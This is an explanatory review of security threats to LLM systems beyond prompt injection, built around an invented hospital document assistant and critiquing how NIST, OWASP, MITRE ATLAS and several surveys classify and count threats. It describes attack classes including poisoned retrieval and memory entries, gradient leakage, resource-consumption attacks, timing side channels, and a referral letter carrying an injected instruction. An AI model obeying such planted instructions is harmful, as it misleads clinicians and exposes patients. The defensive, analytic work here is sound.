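# Under-studied security threats to large language model systems beyond prompt injection

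## How a language model system is built and what counts as a security threat

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It takes a passage, computes how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chatbots, coding assistants and the document assistants that some hospitals now run all combine this operation with a good deal of ordinary software. Security researchers study how somebody could make these systems give away secrets, produce output their owners did not want, or stop working. Much of this research deals with prompt injection and jailbreaks, two attacks made through the model's text input. Comparisons of the literature have found other threats that get less attention. Most of these arise in training data, the numbers that machines exchange during training, document stores, shared hardware and downloaded software.

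Looking at the model alone is therefore too narrow. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats, defines an LLM system as the software components that put a model to use, which may include a user interface, databases and modules that process input and output. The example from here on is a hospital's document assistant. A doctor opens a patient's record, asks what has changed since the last admission, and gets a summary with links to the letters it is based on.

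The hospital is invented, but it draws on two real ones. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel) describes an assistant inside the record system of Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used the assistant. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a similar system at Stanford. The invented hospital also fine-tunes its model jointly with two partner hospitals and gives the assistant a long-term memory, so that the example covers every stage.

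### From training text to weights

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Qwen3-235B, the model that Saint-Luc runs, has about 235 billion weights.

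Pre-training sets the weights. A developer collects an enormous body of text from websites, books and code, and has the model predict each next token in it. The error on a batch of N predictions is

L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log P(next token | tokens before it),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. The gradient is the list of numbers saying how each weight should change to reduce that error. (Strictly, the mathematical gradient ∇L points towards more error, so the training program steps the other way: w ← w − η∇L, where η is a small step size.) A gradient has one entry for every weight, and the program computes it from particular passages of text, so it carries traces of them.

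Anyone whose writing ends up in the collection can influence this stage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* that the collections are too big for developers to audit in full. This allows data poisoning, in which somebody deliberately places harmful examples in the training data. It also allows model collapse, the progressive loss of diversity and accuracy as successive generations of models are trained on model-generated text. The hospital takes no part in this stage and usually cannot check it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building, more so with generative AI than with older predictive systems.

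Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of text. The model's developer does some of it, partly so that the model refuses harmful requests. The hospital then fine-tunes the model further on old discharge letters paired with good summaries. According to Wang and colleagues, people who contribute samples can interfere with fine-tuning, and so can outside trainers who are given the data by an organisation that lacks the machines or expertise to do the training itself.

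The three hospitals in the example do not want to share their letters with anyone, so they use federated learning. Participants keep their data and send only gradients or weight updates to a server, which combines them into one model. Whoever runs the server sees these gradients or updates, and reconstructing private training text from them is called gradient leakage.

### From a question to an answer

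Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights. Saint-Luc does this on its own server, which has eight graphics processors and cost about $400,000. Other programs send text to the model and receive tokens back through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one piece of software can send to another. A gateway program in front of the model enforces usage limits and spreads the load. Stanford's platform picks one of several models based on the number of tokens in the request, and splits the record if it is too long for the model to process at once.

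Apart from its weights, the model works only from the text of the request, called the prompt, which is much longer than the question the doctor typed. The prompt used by Griot and colleagues also includes the date, the doctor's name and role, the patient's age, allergies, chronic conditions and medications, and up to twenty clinical documents, with a limit of 50,000 characters. A large part of a medical file therefore passes through the server for each question. During processing, the server holds a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens already processed so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The same server handles up to fifty requests at once.

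Users can influence this stage through what they send. Administrators have access to nearly everything, as does a cloud company if the hospital rents its machines. Somebody watching the network can see the size and timing of messages even when encryption hides their content. These kinds of access lead to different threats. Model inversion means inferring hidden inputs or attributes of training data from a model's outputs or internal values. A resource consumption attack makes the model do far more computation than the task needs. A side channel leaks information through timing, message size or hardware behaviour instead of through the answer.

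The clinical documents arrive through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which the system fetches documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. The model isn't retrained, so a letter that arrived this morning can affect an answer this afternoon. For patient notes, Saint-Luc's software goes through the signed documents in order of date. For the hospital's internal procedures, it searches using embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The software computes a vector for every stored passage and for the query q, then returns the passages d whose vectors are closest to the query's, commonly measured by the cosine q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖). The store of vectors is a second copy of the documents in another form, and embedding inversion turns it back into text.

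Many people can write to the document stores, but reading is much more tightly controlled. Saint-Luc's assistant takes in notes by the hospital's own staff, the ten most recent letters and reports from other institutions on the Brussels health network, and medical papers from PubMed. When a doctor starts the assistant, the record system issues an access token (a digital pass, unrelated to tokens of text) that lets the program fetch only what that doctor may see. This stops a nurse from pulling up a neighbour's file, but it does not control what the fetched documents contain, so it does not prevent poisoned retrieval or a cruder related attack, blocked retrieval.

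*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) divides an assistant's memory into short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory is the recent conversation, which the software puts back into each new prompt. Long-term memory is a store that outlives the session. Saint-Luc's application keeps no patient data after a session ends. The invented hospital's assistant saves notes, such as how Dr A likes her summaries or which abbreviations the cardiology ward uses, and these notes appear as text in later prompts. Memory poisoning is therefore similar to retrieval poisoning, except that the assistant itself may have written the bad entry, and the entry can reappear months later.

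The last part of the system is the software that connects the other parts. At Saint-Luc it includes an open-source program for running the model, a gateway, a chat interface, a search engine and a converter that turns PDF letters into plain text. The hospital also downloads the model file. Each of these has maintainers, as do its dependencies, so a flaw introduced by someone who has never heard of the hospital can reach it through a package or model file.

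### Three properties to protect

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can learn it. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intended. Availability means that the system responds when people need it.

In the example, confidentiality would be breached if a ward clerk got the assistant to show him the psychiatric letters of a patient whose records he has no reason to see. Integrity would be breached if someone with write access changed a figure in the hospital's dosing procedure and the assistant gave a doctor the wrong dose, with a link to the official document. Availability would be breached if a stream of long requests tied up the server while the emergency department waited. Saint-Luc's server sustains about two requests per second under load, which is ample for a hospital,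 but an attacker could easily exceed that with a script.

Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to write "privacy" where the rest of computer security writes "confidentiality", and that they use it for both personal data and company secrets, such as a model's weights. Stealing a model and exposing a patient's data therefore both count as privacy attacks.

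### Who is attacking, and with what access

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. The hospital's assistant needs several. In one, the operator of the federated server sees every gradient, changes nothing, and wants to recover the letters. In another, an outsider can send the hospital a referral letter, never sees an answer, and wants the assistant to recommend a certain clinic. A defence against the first attacker may be useless against the second. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which threat model the experiment assumed, because some assume more access or knowledge than a real attacker would probably have.

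The most common labels for attacks describe the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define "white-box" more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call everything between that and black-box "gray-box." They regard black-box attacks as the most practical because these need only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

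An attacker's access can also differ from one part of the system to another. A doctor at Saint-Luc has black-box access to the assistant. But anyone can download the weights of Qwen3-235B, and Wang and colleagues count anyone who has downloaded a public model as a white-box attacker. A stranger could develop an attack on those weights and then try it on the hospital without seeing the hospital's prompts or documents. Fine-tuning would make this harder because the hospital's weights would then differ from the public ones, though probably not by much. A thief who copies the vector store has the embeddings and perhaps nothing else.

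### Attack, vulnerability, failure

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone does. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit one. An accidental failure causes harm without anyone intending it.

Hospital assistants fail by accident fairly often. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues estimate 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, where a hallucination is a statement with no support in the patient's record and an inaccuracy is one that contradicts it. During the one-month pilot at Saint-Luc, doctors rated 47 answers and marked 22 of them down, most often because something was missing. One doctor wrote that no response had come after three minutes. Doctors could have rated 815 answers, so the 47 ratings are weak evidence of how often such failures occur, but they show that to staff on the ward, an accidental failure looks just like an attack.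 An answer may never come because the server is slow, because too many legitimate users are on the system, or because someone is deliberately sending requests that take a lot of computation.

Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidental flaws such as inaccuracy from their taxonomy and say that the literature on attacks does too. This distinction is reasonable, but several threats can arise either by accident or through an attack. Machine-written text can accumulate in training data because people find it convenient to publish or because someone wants to damage the next model. An assistant can quote a wrong dose because an employee forgot to update the procedure or because an intruder edited it.

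The difference matters most for measurement. An average over ordinary use, like Stanford's, is the right figure for accidents, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk from an attacker, who will look for the one input on which the system does worst and use it repeatedly. Defences overlap more than measurements do. For example, a limit on requests per user stops both a runaway script and a hostile one.

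### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction, overriding what the developer or user asked for. It works because instructions and data arrive in one stream of tokens with no reliable boundary between them. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. In the hospital, a letter from outside could contain an instruction that makes the assistant write the summary the letter's author wants. A poisoned document can instead state something false without giving any instruction, so that the model produces a wrong answer while doing exactly what the doctor asked.

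A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce content its safety training is meant to prevent, as when an employee coaxes the hospital's assistant into explaining how to make a poison. The user is the attacker and is trying to get around the developer's rules. Vassilev and colleagues put jailbreaks in a separate category, misuse, while Moia and colleagues classify them as attacks on integrity because the model no longer behaves as its developers programmed it to. Moia and colleagues also note that authors often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably.

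## How threat taxonomies sort the risks and what each leaves out

The disagreement over where to file jailbreaks has no right answer, because anyone who draws up a taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting threats, has to choose what to sort by. The choice could be the attacker's goal, how much harm practitioners expect, the steps in the attack, when in the model's life the attack happens, or whether the flaw comes from AI. Security teams use taxonomies as checklists, so they can easily overlook a threat that has no category. This doesn't show that a missing category is the reason few researchers work on a threat.

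### Sorting by the attacker's goal

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attacks on five axes: the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and access, and knowledge. The index at the front uses only two of these. It separates predictive AI, such as a program that flags suspicious X-rays, from generative AI, such as language models, and groups the attacks on each under availability, integrity, privacy and supply chain. Generative AI also has a heading for misuse. The index lists supply chain alongside the attacker's goals, although it is more a route into a system than a goal.

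Sorting by goal suits a hospital manager who wants to know what could go wrong, but it causes repetition because one method can serve several goals. Seven of the 20 entries in the generative half of the index are either prompt injection or indirect prompt injection, in which the injected text comes from a document or web page instead of the user. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that model poisoning has three separate identifiers, and that Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs describe the same attacks in terms of different objectives. Their guide sorts by technical method and lists eleven attacks.

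The split between predictive and generative AI causes a bigger problem. The index lists energy-latency attacks (another name for resource consumption attacks) and Reconstruction (the recovery of training data) only under predictive AI. For language models, the availability heading contains only data poisoning and the two kinds of prompt injection, even though language models have no inherent protection against wasted computation. A plausible explanation is that research on both attacks began with predictive systems, before generative ones were common.

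An index is limited evidence of what a taxonomy covers, and Vassilev and colleagues say they did not intend theirs to be exhaustive. NIST lists no successor to their March 2025 edition, but since June 2025 it has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index begins.

### Ranking by practical risk

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications does the same for software built on language models. Practitioners pay attention to this list. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the newest edition in the first 48 hours. But because the list is limited to ten entries, it leaves out any risk ranked lower.

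The first edition of OWASP's list, from 2023, had separate entries for Model Denial of Service and Model Theft. The 2025 edition combined them under Unbounded Consumption, which OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines as a failure to stop users from running the model excessively. The new entry covers financial harm as well as unresponsive service. In a "denial of wallet" attack, the attacker runs up the bill of a company that pays for its model by use. OWASP included model theft because, in its view, cloning a model through its API depends on the same weakness as exhausting it, since both require a great many queries.

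Grouping model theft with denial of service makes sense for defenders, since a cap on queries hinders both, but it makes the OWASP list harder to use for gauging how much research each threat has received. Three of the combined entry's seven example vulnerabilities concern copying a model or stealing its weights, and so do most of its ten references. Only two references are about resource exhaustion: a paper on "sponge examples", which are inputs that drive up a neural network's energy use, and a report of an incident at the software company Sourcegraph. Someone counting papers by OWASP category would count much of the model-theft literature as research on denial of service.

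The 2025 edition also introduced Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, an entry on the risks of systems that use RAG. OWASP published the third edition on 3 August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, all ten categories carried over, but System Prompt Leakage was renamed Hidden Context Exposure and its scope was widened. The new edition did not restore the entry for model theft. Eight of the ten categories changed rank. Unbounded Consumption rose furthest, from tenth to sixth, while Vector and Embedding Weaknesses fell from eighth to ninth.

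OWASP based its earlier rankings on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026 it also used recorded incidents, which counted for one-quarter of the ranking, while the practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to assign a risk.

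The two sources differed most usefully on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams defend hard against it, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be true, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would be the same if prompt injection were doing less damage than people fear.

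The weights don't obviously explain the result either. If OWASP had applied them to ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Sensitive Information Disclosure, for which Invicti reports full agreement between the vote and the incident data, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP may have weighted a different kind of score, or its editors may have overruled the weighted result.

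By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data and finished seventh overall. Votes measure what is on practitioners' minds, so a threat that few of them have heard of will rank low. Incident data can correct for this only when a threat produces reported incidents. Nobody would file a report, for example, if the operator of the hospitals' federated server secretly reconstructed discharge letters from gradients.

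### Sorting by tactic, life-cycle stage and origin

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains a knowledge base of attacks on AI called ATLAS. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders break into computer networks. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal at a given step) and technique (the way of achieving it). For example, the technique "Exfiltration via ML Inference API" covers getting information out of a model by querying it, and includes narrower techniques such as "Invert ML Model". Kiribuchi and colleagues value ATLAS for tying techniques to documented cases, which helps defenders judge whether an attack is realistic. Because it relies on such cases, ATLAS is slow to cover attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has yet seen in use.

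Life-cycle taxonomies sort attacks by when they happen. Hu and colleagues, in a survey reviewed by Kiribuchi and colleagues, map attacks to data collection, preprocessing, training and inference. De Maio and colleagues also organise a survey by life-cycle stage, and Chu combines system layers with time. Every attack happens at some point, so these taxonomies can accommodate nearly any attack. Their weakness is that one attack may span several stages. An attacker can plant a poisoned document during data collection, and it may do no harm until a user asks the right question a year later. Kiribuchi and colleagues find this fault in the *AI Quality Management Guideline*, which scatters its explanations of single attacks across deeply nested subsections.

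A 2024 survey by Yao and colleagues divides vulnerabilities into those inherent to AI and those that are not. Kiribuchi and colleagues list model extraction and remote code execution among the risks the survey identifies. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, is specific to machine learning. Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine, predates language models. The division helps decide who should deal with a flaw, because an organization's ordinary security staff should already know how to handle vulnerabilities that aren't inherent to AI. It is harder to apply when a conventional weakness combines with one specific to AI.

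### Four threats in five taxonomies

Four threats to the hospital's assistant show where the categories fit badly:

- Model collapse reduces the quality of the next model the hospital downloads.
- Gradient leakage exposes discharge letters during the joint fine-tuning.
- Someone plants a document in the hospital's store that stops the assistant from answering certain questions.
- An eavesdropper on the network works out what a doctor is asking about from the timing of encrypted messages.

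The placements in the table are judgements based on the wording of the categories and, for NIST and ATLAS, on the correspondences that Kiribuchi and colleagues drew up in June 2025. A specialist could dispute several placements, and MITRE may have filled some of the gaps in ATLAS since then.

| Sorted by | Model collapse | Gradient leakage | Document that blocks answers | Timing leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
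| Attacker's goal (NIST, 2025) | Data Poisoning if deliberate; out of scope if accidental | Reconstruction, but only under predictive AI | Indirect Prompt Injection, if the document gives an instruction | Privacy heading, but no matching attack |
| Ranked risk (OWASP, 2026) | No entry for the cause; Misinformation covers some results | Sensitive Information Disclosure, loosely | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, or Data and Model Poisoning | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
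| Tactic and technique (ATLAS, mid-2025) | Erode Dataset Integrity if deliberate; nothing if accidental | Invert ML Model, an awkward fit | RAG Poisoning | No close match |
| Life-cycle stage | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Inference | Inference |
| Inherent to AI? (Yao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Model collapse fits these taxonomies worst. NIST and ATLAS deal with attackers, and model collapse usually has none. OWASP includes accidents, such as the errors a model makes unprompted, in its Misinformation entry. But that entry concerns false output, whatever the cause, and OWASP's poisoning entry requires that somebody manipulated the data. Neither fits a model that gradually degrades because people trained it on machine-written text for convenience and without meaning harm.

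OWASP's list covers the timing leak only because its Sensitive Information Disclosure entry is broad enough to include any unauthorised channel. In the 2025 list, the term "side-channel" appears under Unbounded Consumption, where it refers to stealing a model's weights and architecture. Kiribuchi and colleagues match NIST's index entry "Leaking information from user interactions" to prompt injection, although its name would also fit the timing leak. The one hardware attack in their guide is Rowhammer, which interferes with a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. They found no ATLAS technique for it, and the closest NIST entry was Model Extraction.

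The existing categories for gradient leakage suit other systems. NIST's Reconstruction entry would cover it if hospitals were jointly training an X-ray classifier rather than a language model. ATLAS lists "Invert ML Model" under exfiltration through the inference API, but the operator of a federated server doesn't need that API because it already receives the gradients. Gradient leakage may fit better in OWASP's separate 2026 guide to data security, which covers data from training sets to outputs.

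The blocking document is the best covered of the four, but its place in the NIST taxonomy depends on whether it contains an instruction for the model to follow. If it doesn't, the nearest category is data poisoning, though a document in a retrieval store isn't training data.

### From OWASP's risks to software weaknesses

Several groups have tried to connect the many taxonomies in use. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. Two of the nine come from NIST, but neither is the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. In September 2026 OWASP added a larger resource, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

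In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) work at a finer level, mapping OWASP's risks to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of recurring software flaws. Each CWE entry describes an underlying mistake, such as the one that makes SQL injection possible, and has a number that programmers have long used to label and track bugs. Singh and colleagues looked for weaknesses whose description, consequences and context matched each OWASP risk, then grouped the matches into ten classes of familiar web vulnerability.

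Nine of the ten risks have at least one CWE number. Unbounded Consumption corresponds to CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption, and CWE-834, excessive iteration. Developers would recognise both from ordinary software and have some idea how to address them. Prompt injection shares several numbers with older injection attacks and also has one made for language models, CWE-1427. Misinformation has no number because, as Singh and colleagues explain, it comes from how models generate text and not from a mistake in implementing the software. Model collapse would presumably have no number for the same reason.

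The mapping also includes CWE-208, observable timing discrepancy, which describes fairly well what the eavesdropper exploits in the timing leak. Singh and colleagues, however, assign it to Embedding Weaknesses. The match is loose, because someone who has stolen an embedding can try to turn it back into text without timing anything. Sensitive Information Disclosure gets only CWE-200, a very general entry for exposed information, and System Prompt Leakage gets the same one. A security team using this table would look for timing leaks in its vector search and could miss them in the traffic between doctor and assistant.

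The two numbers for Data and Model Poisoning, CWE-345 and CWE-347, also cover only part of the risk. They concern failures to verify where data came from or whether a digital signature is valid. Such checks catch a model file that somebody swapped in transit, but not a genuine, correctly downloaded web page that contains harmful or machine-written text. Singh and colleagues also used OWASP's 2025 list, which matters little because the categories barely changed in 2026.

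### Missing categories and missing research

A threat with no category might go unstudied because nobody thinks of it, but the lack of study might also be why it has no category. The NIST taxonomy grew out of a literature review with more than 400 references, so an attack with few papers had little chance of being included. Similarly, OWASP adds a threat to its list once enough practitioners worry about it, and ATLAS favors documented cases. A gap in any of the three may only mean that few people work on the subject.

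Researchers can study threats that have no category in a taxonomy. Kiribuchi and colleagues drew on published work to describe five attacks missing from ATLAS: attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer. The paper on sponge examples dates from 2020, three years before OWASP had a list for language models. A category also does not guarantee attention. Denial of service had its own entry in OWASP's first edition, but literature comparisons have still counted it among the neglected threats.

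A category could still prompt some additional research. In 2025, OWASP removed its entry for model theft and added one for embeddings, so researchers could look for this effect by counting papers on each topic before and after the change and comparing the trends with those for a topic whose entry stayed the same. Neither Kiribuchi and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues set out to do this. The result would be hard to interpret, because OWASP probably added the embeddings entry in response to companies' growing use of RAG, which would have attracted researchers anyway.

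The effect on surveys is much easier to see. Singh and colleagues used their mapping of OWASP risks to CWE numbers to guide the keywords and inclusion criteria for their literature search. Their table comparing their survey with eleven earlier ones has a column for each of the ten OWASP risks. A search built this way could easily miss a paper on gradient leakage, and a survey that ignored the subject would look no less complete in the comparison. A missing category can therefore make a threat under-studied in the sense that surveys omit it, even if many primary studies exist. There is little evidence that a missing category also reduces the number of primary studies.

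## How researchers decide that a threat is under-studied

When researchers call a threat under-studied, they may mean that surveys omit it, that it has few primary studies, or that it gets less study than its severity warrants, however many papers there are. Primary studies are papers that report an attack, defence, measurement or proof of their own.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Researchers can check whether surveys omit a threat by counting the surveys that cover it, and whether primary studies are lacking by counting the papers on it. To show that a threat gets less study than its severity warrants, they have to compare the number of papers with an estimate of harm. Ideally, that estimate comes from someone other than the person arguing that the threat deserves more attention.

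A threat can be under-studied by one measure but not another. Ten surveys might each give it a paragraph but cite the same two experiments. A threat with hundreds of papers could be missing from every security survey because another field publishes the work. Three papers may be enough for an attack that does little damage. People deciding what to fund presumably care most about severity, but counting surveys and papers is much easier, and researchers have mostly done that.

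### Four surveys and a selection rule

In *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues looked for neglected threats by listing 17 vulnerabilities and checking which of four earlier surveys discuss each one. They chose eight for detailed treatment. Three of the earlier surveys are by Yao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues. The paper's text attributes the fourth to Zhang and colleagues, but its bibliography lists the authors as Das, Amini and Wu.

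Two of the eight, model collapse and gradient leakage, arise in training. Four arise during inference: hallucination, model misuse (using a working model for harm, such as writing phishing emails), model inversion and denial of service. The last two, API security risks and dependency risks, arise in deployment. Dependency risks are weaknesses in the documents, plug-ins and libraries that an application relies on, above all in RAG systems. The other nine vulnerabilities each get a short summary. They include prompt injection, jailbreaks, data poisoning and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular text was in the training data.

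The paper words its selection rule in two ways. The abstract prioritises vulnerabilities "absent in at least three of these works", so a threat qualifies if at most one of the four surveys covers it. The methods section includes those "not covered by at least three out of the four selected surveys", which most naturally means that fewer than three surveys cover the threat. Under that reading, a threat covered by exactly two surveys also qualifies.

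The researchers probably used the looser version. They say that threats in at least three surveys get the brief treatment, so under the stricter version a threat in exactly two would get neither the brief treatment nor the fuller one.

With only four surveys, the difference is large. Suppose half of all surveys cover a threat, and somebody picks four at random from a large pool. The chance that at most one of the four covers the threat is 5/16, or 31%, and the chance that at most two do is 11/16, or 69%. Under the looser version, a threat that half the field's surveys discuss would count as neglected more often than not.

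Denial of service may be a real case of this. Moia and colleagues, who also compared surveys, mark disruption as covered by Yao and colleagues but not by Das and colleagues or Yan and colleagues. So c, the number of surveys that cover the threat, is 1 or 2, depending on whether Huang and colleagues cover it. If c is 2, denial of service is neglected under one wording but not the other.

De Maio and colleagues call their four surveys major but give no other reason for choosing them. The choice matters because one of the four, by Yan and colleagues, is about privacy. De Maio and colleagues note that it leaves out denial of service, model collapse and dependency risks in RAG, and Wang and colleagues mark it in a comparison table as covering privacy risks but not security risks. This survey is therefore likely to omit a threat unrelated to privacy. If it does, then under the looser wording the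 threat stays off the neglected list only if the other three surveys all cover it.

### What the rule selects

Having chosen the threats, De Maio and colleagues searched for papers on each and kept 66 in total, including a few on the nine widely covered vulnerabilities. Grouping their references by the subsection that discusses them gives these counts for the eight:

| Threat | Phase | Papers |
|---|---|---|
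| Model misuse | Inference | 18 |
| Hallucination | Inference | 10 |
| Model collapse | Training | 6 |
| Gradient leakage | Training | 6 |
| API security risks | Deployment | 6 |
| Denial of service | Inference | 3 |
| Dependency risks | Deployment | 3 |
| Model inversion | Inference | 2 |

Misuse and hallucination account for 28 of the 54 papers, and De Maio and colleagues say they are the most frequently studied of the eight threats. They are still on the list of neglected threats because the rule only tests whether surveys of LLM security mention a threat. Survey writers often leave these two out on purpose, not because research is lacking. Wang and colleagues set hallucination aside when they discuss bad training data, and Moia and colleagues exclude the consequences of misuse because their subject is attacks on LLM systems.

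De Maio and colleagues' claim that hallucination is under-studied doesn't hold even for surveys, because the ten papers they cite include a survey devoted to it. Hallucination is missing only from the kind of survey they compared. Hallucinations that attackers provoke deliberately, for example by altering the documents that a RAG system retrieves, might well be under-studied. One of the ten papers tests this, but the count for hallucination in general doesn't show whether they are.

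Misuse also raises a problem of definition. One of the 18 papers listed under it presents an automated jailbreak method, although De Maio and colleagues list jailbreaks among the widely covered threats. Two of the six papers under API security risks are about prompt injection. A 2021 paper by Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from GPT-2 appears under both memorisation, which De Maio and colleagues treat as well covered, and model inversion, which they treat as neglected. The number of papers counted for a threat therefore depends partly on how the reviewer sorts them among overlapping categories.

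De Maio and colleagues also count papers by phase: 39 on inference, 18 on training and 10 on deployment. These add up to 67, one more than the total, apparently because they count the paper by Carlini and colleagues in two phases. They conclude that researchers concentrate on inference and that deployment is the least studied phase. But 28 of the 39 inference papers concern misuse or hallucination. Without those 28, the concentration on inference disappears, because only 11 inference papers remain, fewer than on training and one more than on deployment.

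A more basic problem is that the phase totals reflect what De Maio and colleagues chose to cite, so they are of little use for estimating how much research exists. For each of the nine widely covered vulnerabilities, they cite only one or two works as a starting point for the reader. Prompt injection gets one paper, fewer than model inversion. Comparisons among the other eight vulnerabilities are more informative because they ran the same kind of search for each. In those comparisons, denial of service, dependency risks and model inversion have the fewest primary studies.

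### Denial of service and the missing preprints

De Maio and colleagues write that only one relevant study of denial of service offers experimental validation or mitigation. In that 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues disrupted OpenAI's GPT-4o for less than a dollar.

This is hard to reconcile with *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews more than twenty such attacks, the earliest from 2020. Some were published too late for De Maio and colleagues to consider, since they submitted their article in September 2025, but the review lists at least three attacks on language models from 2024, besides the paper by Gao and colleagues.

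A likely part of the explanation is that De Maio and colleagues generally excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Excluding them is a reasonable way to keep unreliable results out of a survey, but it makes the survey a poor guide to whether a threat has few primary studies, because research on the newest topics has had the least time to pass through review. Such a survey will tend to find that emerging threats lack experiments, even when preprints reporting those experiments are easy to find.

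The exclusion can't be the whole explanation, though. De Maio and colleagues made exceptions for relevant or influential work, and they cite ten of their 66 papers as preprints, including the one by Gao and colleagues. They could also have admitted other preprints on denial of service, if they had found them.

The search may have missed relevant papers because of its terms. The researchers' standard query combined "large language models" or "LLM" with the name of the vulnerability, and they added synonyms where they saw fit. Zhang and colleagues complain that terminology is inconsistent, and the attacks they review go by names such as sponge examples, slowdown and overthinking. A search for "denial of service" could easily miss a paper that uses one of these names. The same problem would affect any threat without an agreed name, so keyword counts are probably least reliable for new threats.

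The judgment that denial of service is under-studied is now out of date. The topic has its own review, and new primary studies such as *BenchOverflow* (2026) and *Chatter Attack* (2026) have kept appearing. However, there may still be few studies that assume an ordinary user typing ordinary text. According to *BenchOverflow*, earlier attacks generally needed privileged conditions, such as white-box access or control over training data.

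### Disruption in 23 earlier surveys

Moia and colleagues compared many more surveys than De Maio and colleagues did. Their search returned 2,217 records, and screening left them with 81 reviews of LLM security and privacy, along with the attack and defence papers that were their main interest. They describe 23 of the most relevant reviews in a table with five headings for attacks: jailbreaks, privacy, poisoning, disruption (roughly, attacks on availability) and flaws in LLM applications.

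Jailbreaks, privacy and poisoning each appear in at least twelve of the 23 reviews, while disruption appears in only about five. If four of these reviews were drawn at random, there would be a more than 80% chance that at most one covered disruption. De Maio and colleagues would therefore probably have listed denial of service as neglected even if they had started from a different four. Their verdict is sound on the narrow question of what surveys contained up to 2025.

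Some of the difference comes from specialised reviews. Moia and colleagues classify twelve of the 23 reviews as limited to one class of attack or one kind of model. They note that the reviews of a single attack class cover privacy, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks or prompt injection. None of the 23 focuses on disruption. The gap is smaller but still present among the eleven reviews with a wider scope, where nearly all cover jailbreaks and about a third cover disruption.

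The table is much less useful for the other threats. Gradient leakage and model inversion would both fall under privacy, so a review can be marked as covering privacy without mentioning either. Model collapse has no heading of its own.

The search behind the table could also have favoured some subjects, although probably not by much. Moia and colleagues named jailbreaks, prompt injection, side channels, membership inference and backdoors in their query, but not denial of service, model collapse or gradient leakage. General terms such as "attack", "risk" and "security" should still have caught most of the relevant papers. The search was most likely to miss papers that treat model collapse purely as a statistical problem.

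Tables like this also call for caution because researchers draw them up partly to show why another survey is worth publishing, and they choose the columns. Moia and colleagues mark their own survey as covering all five kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues use quite different columns and tick every one for their own survey. The individual marks may all be accurate, but such a table will naturally feature the gaps that its authors have just filled.

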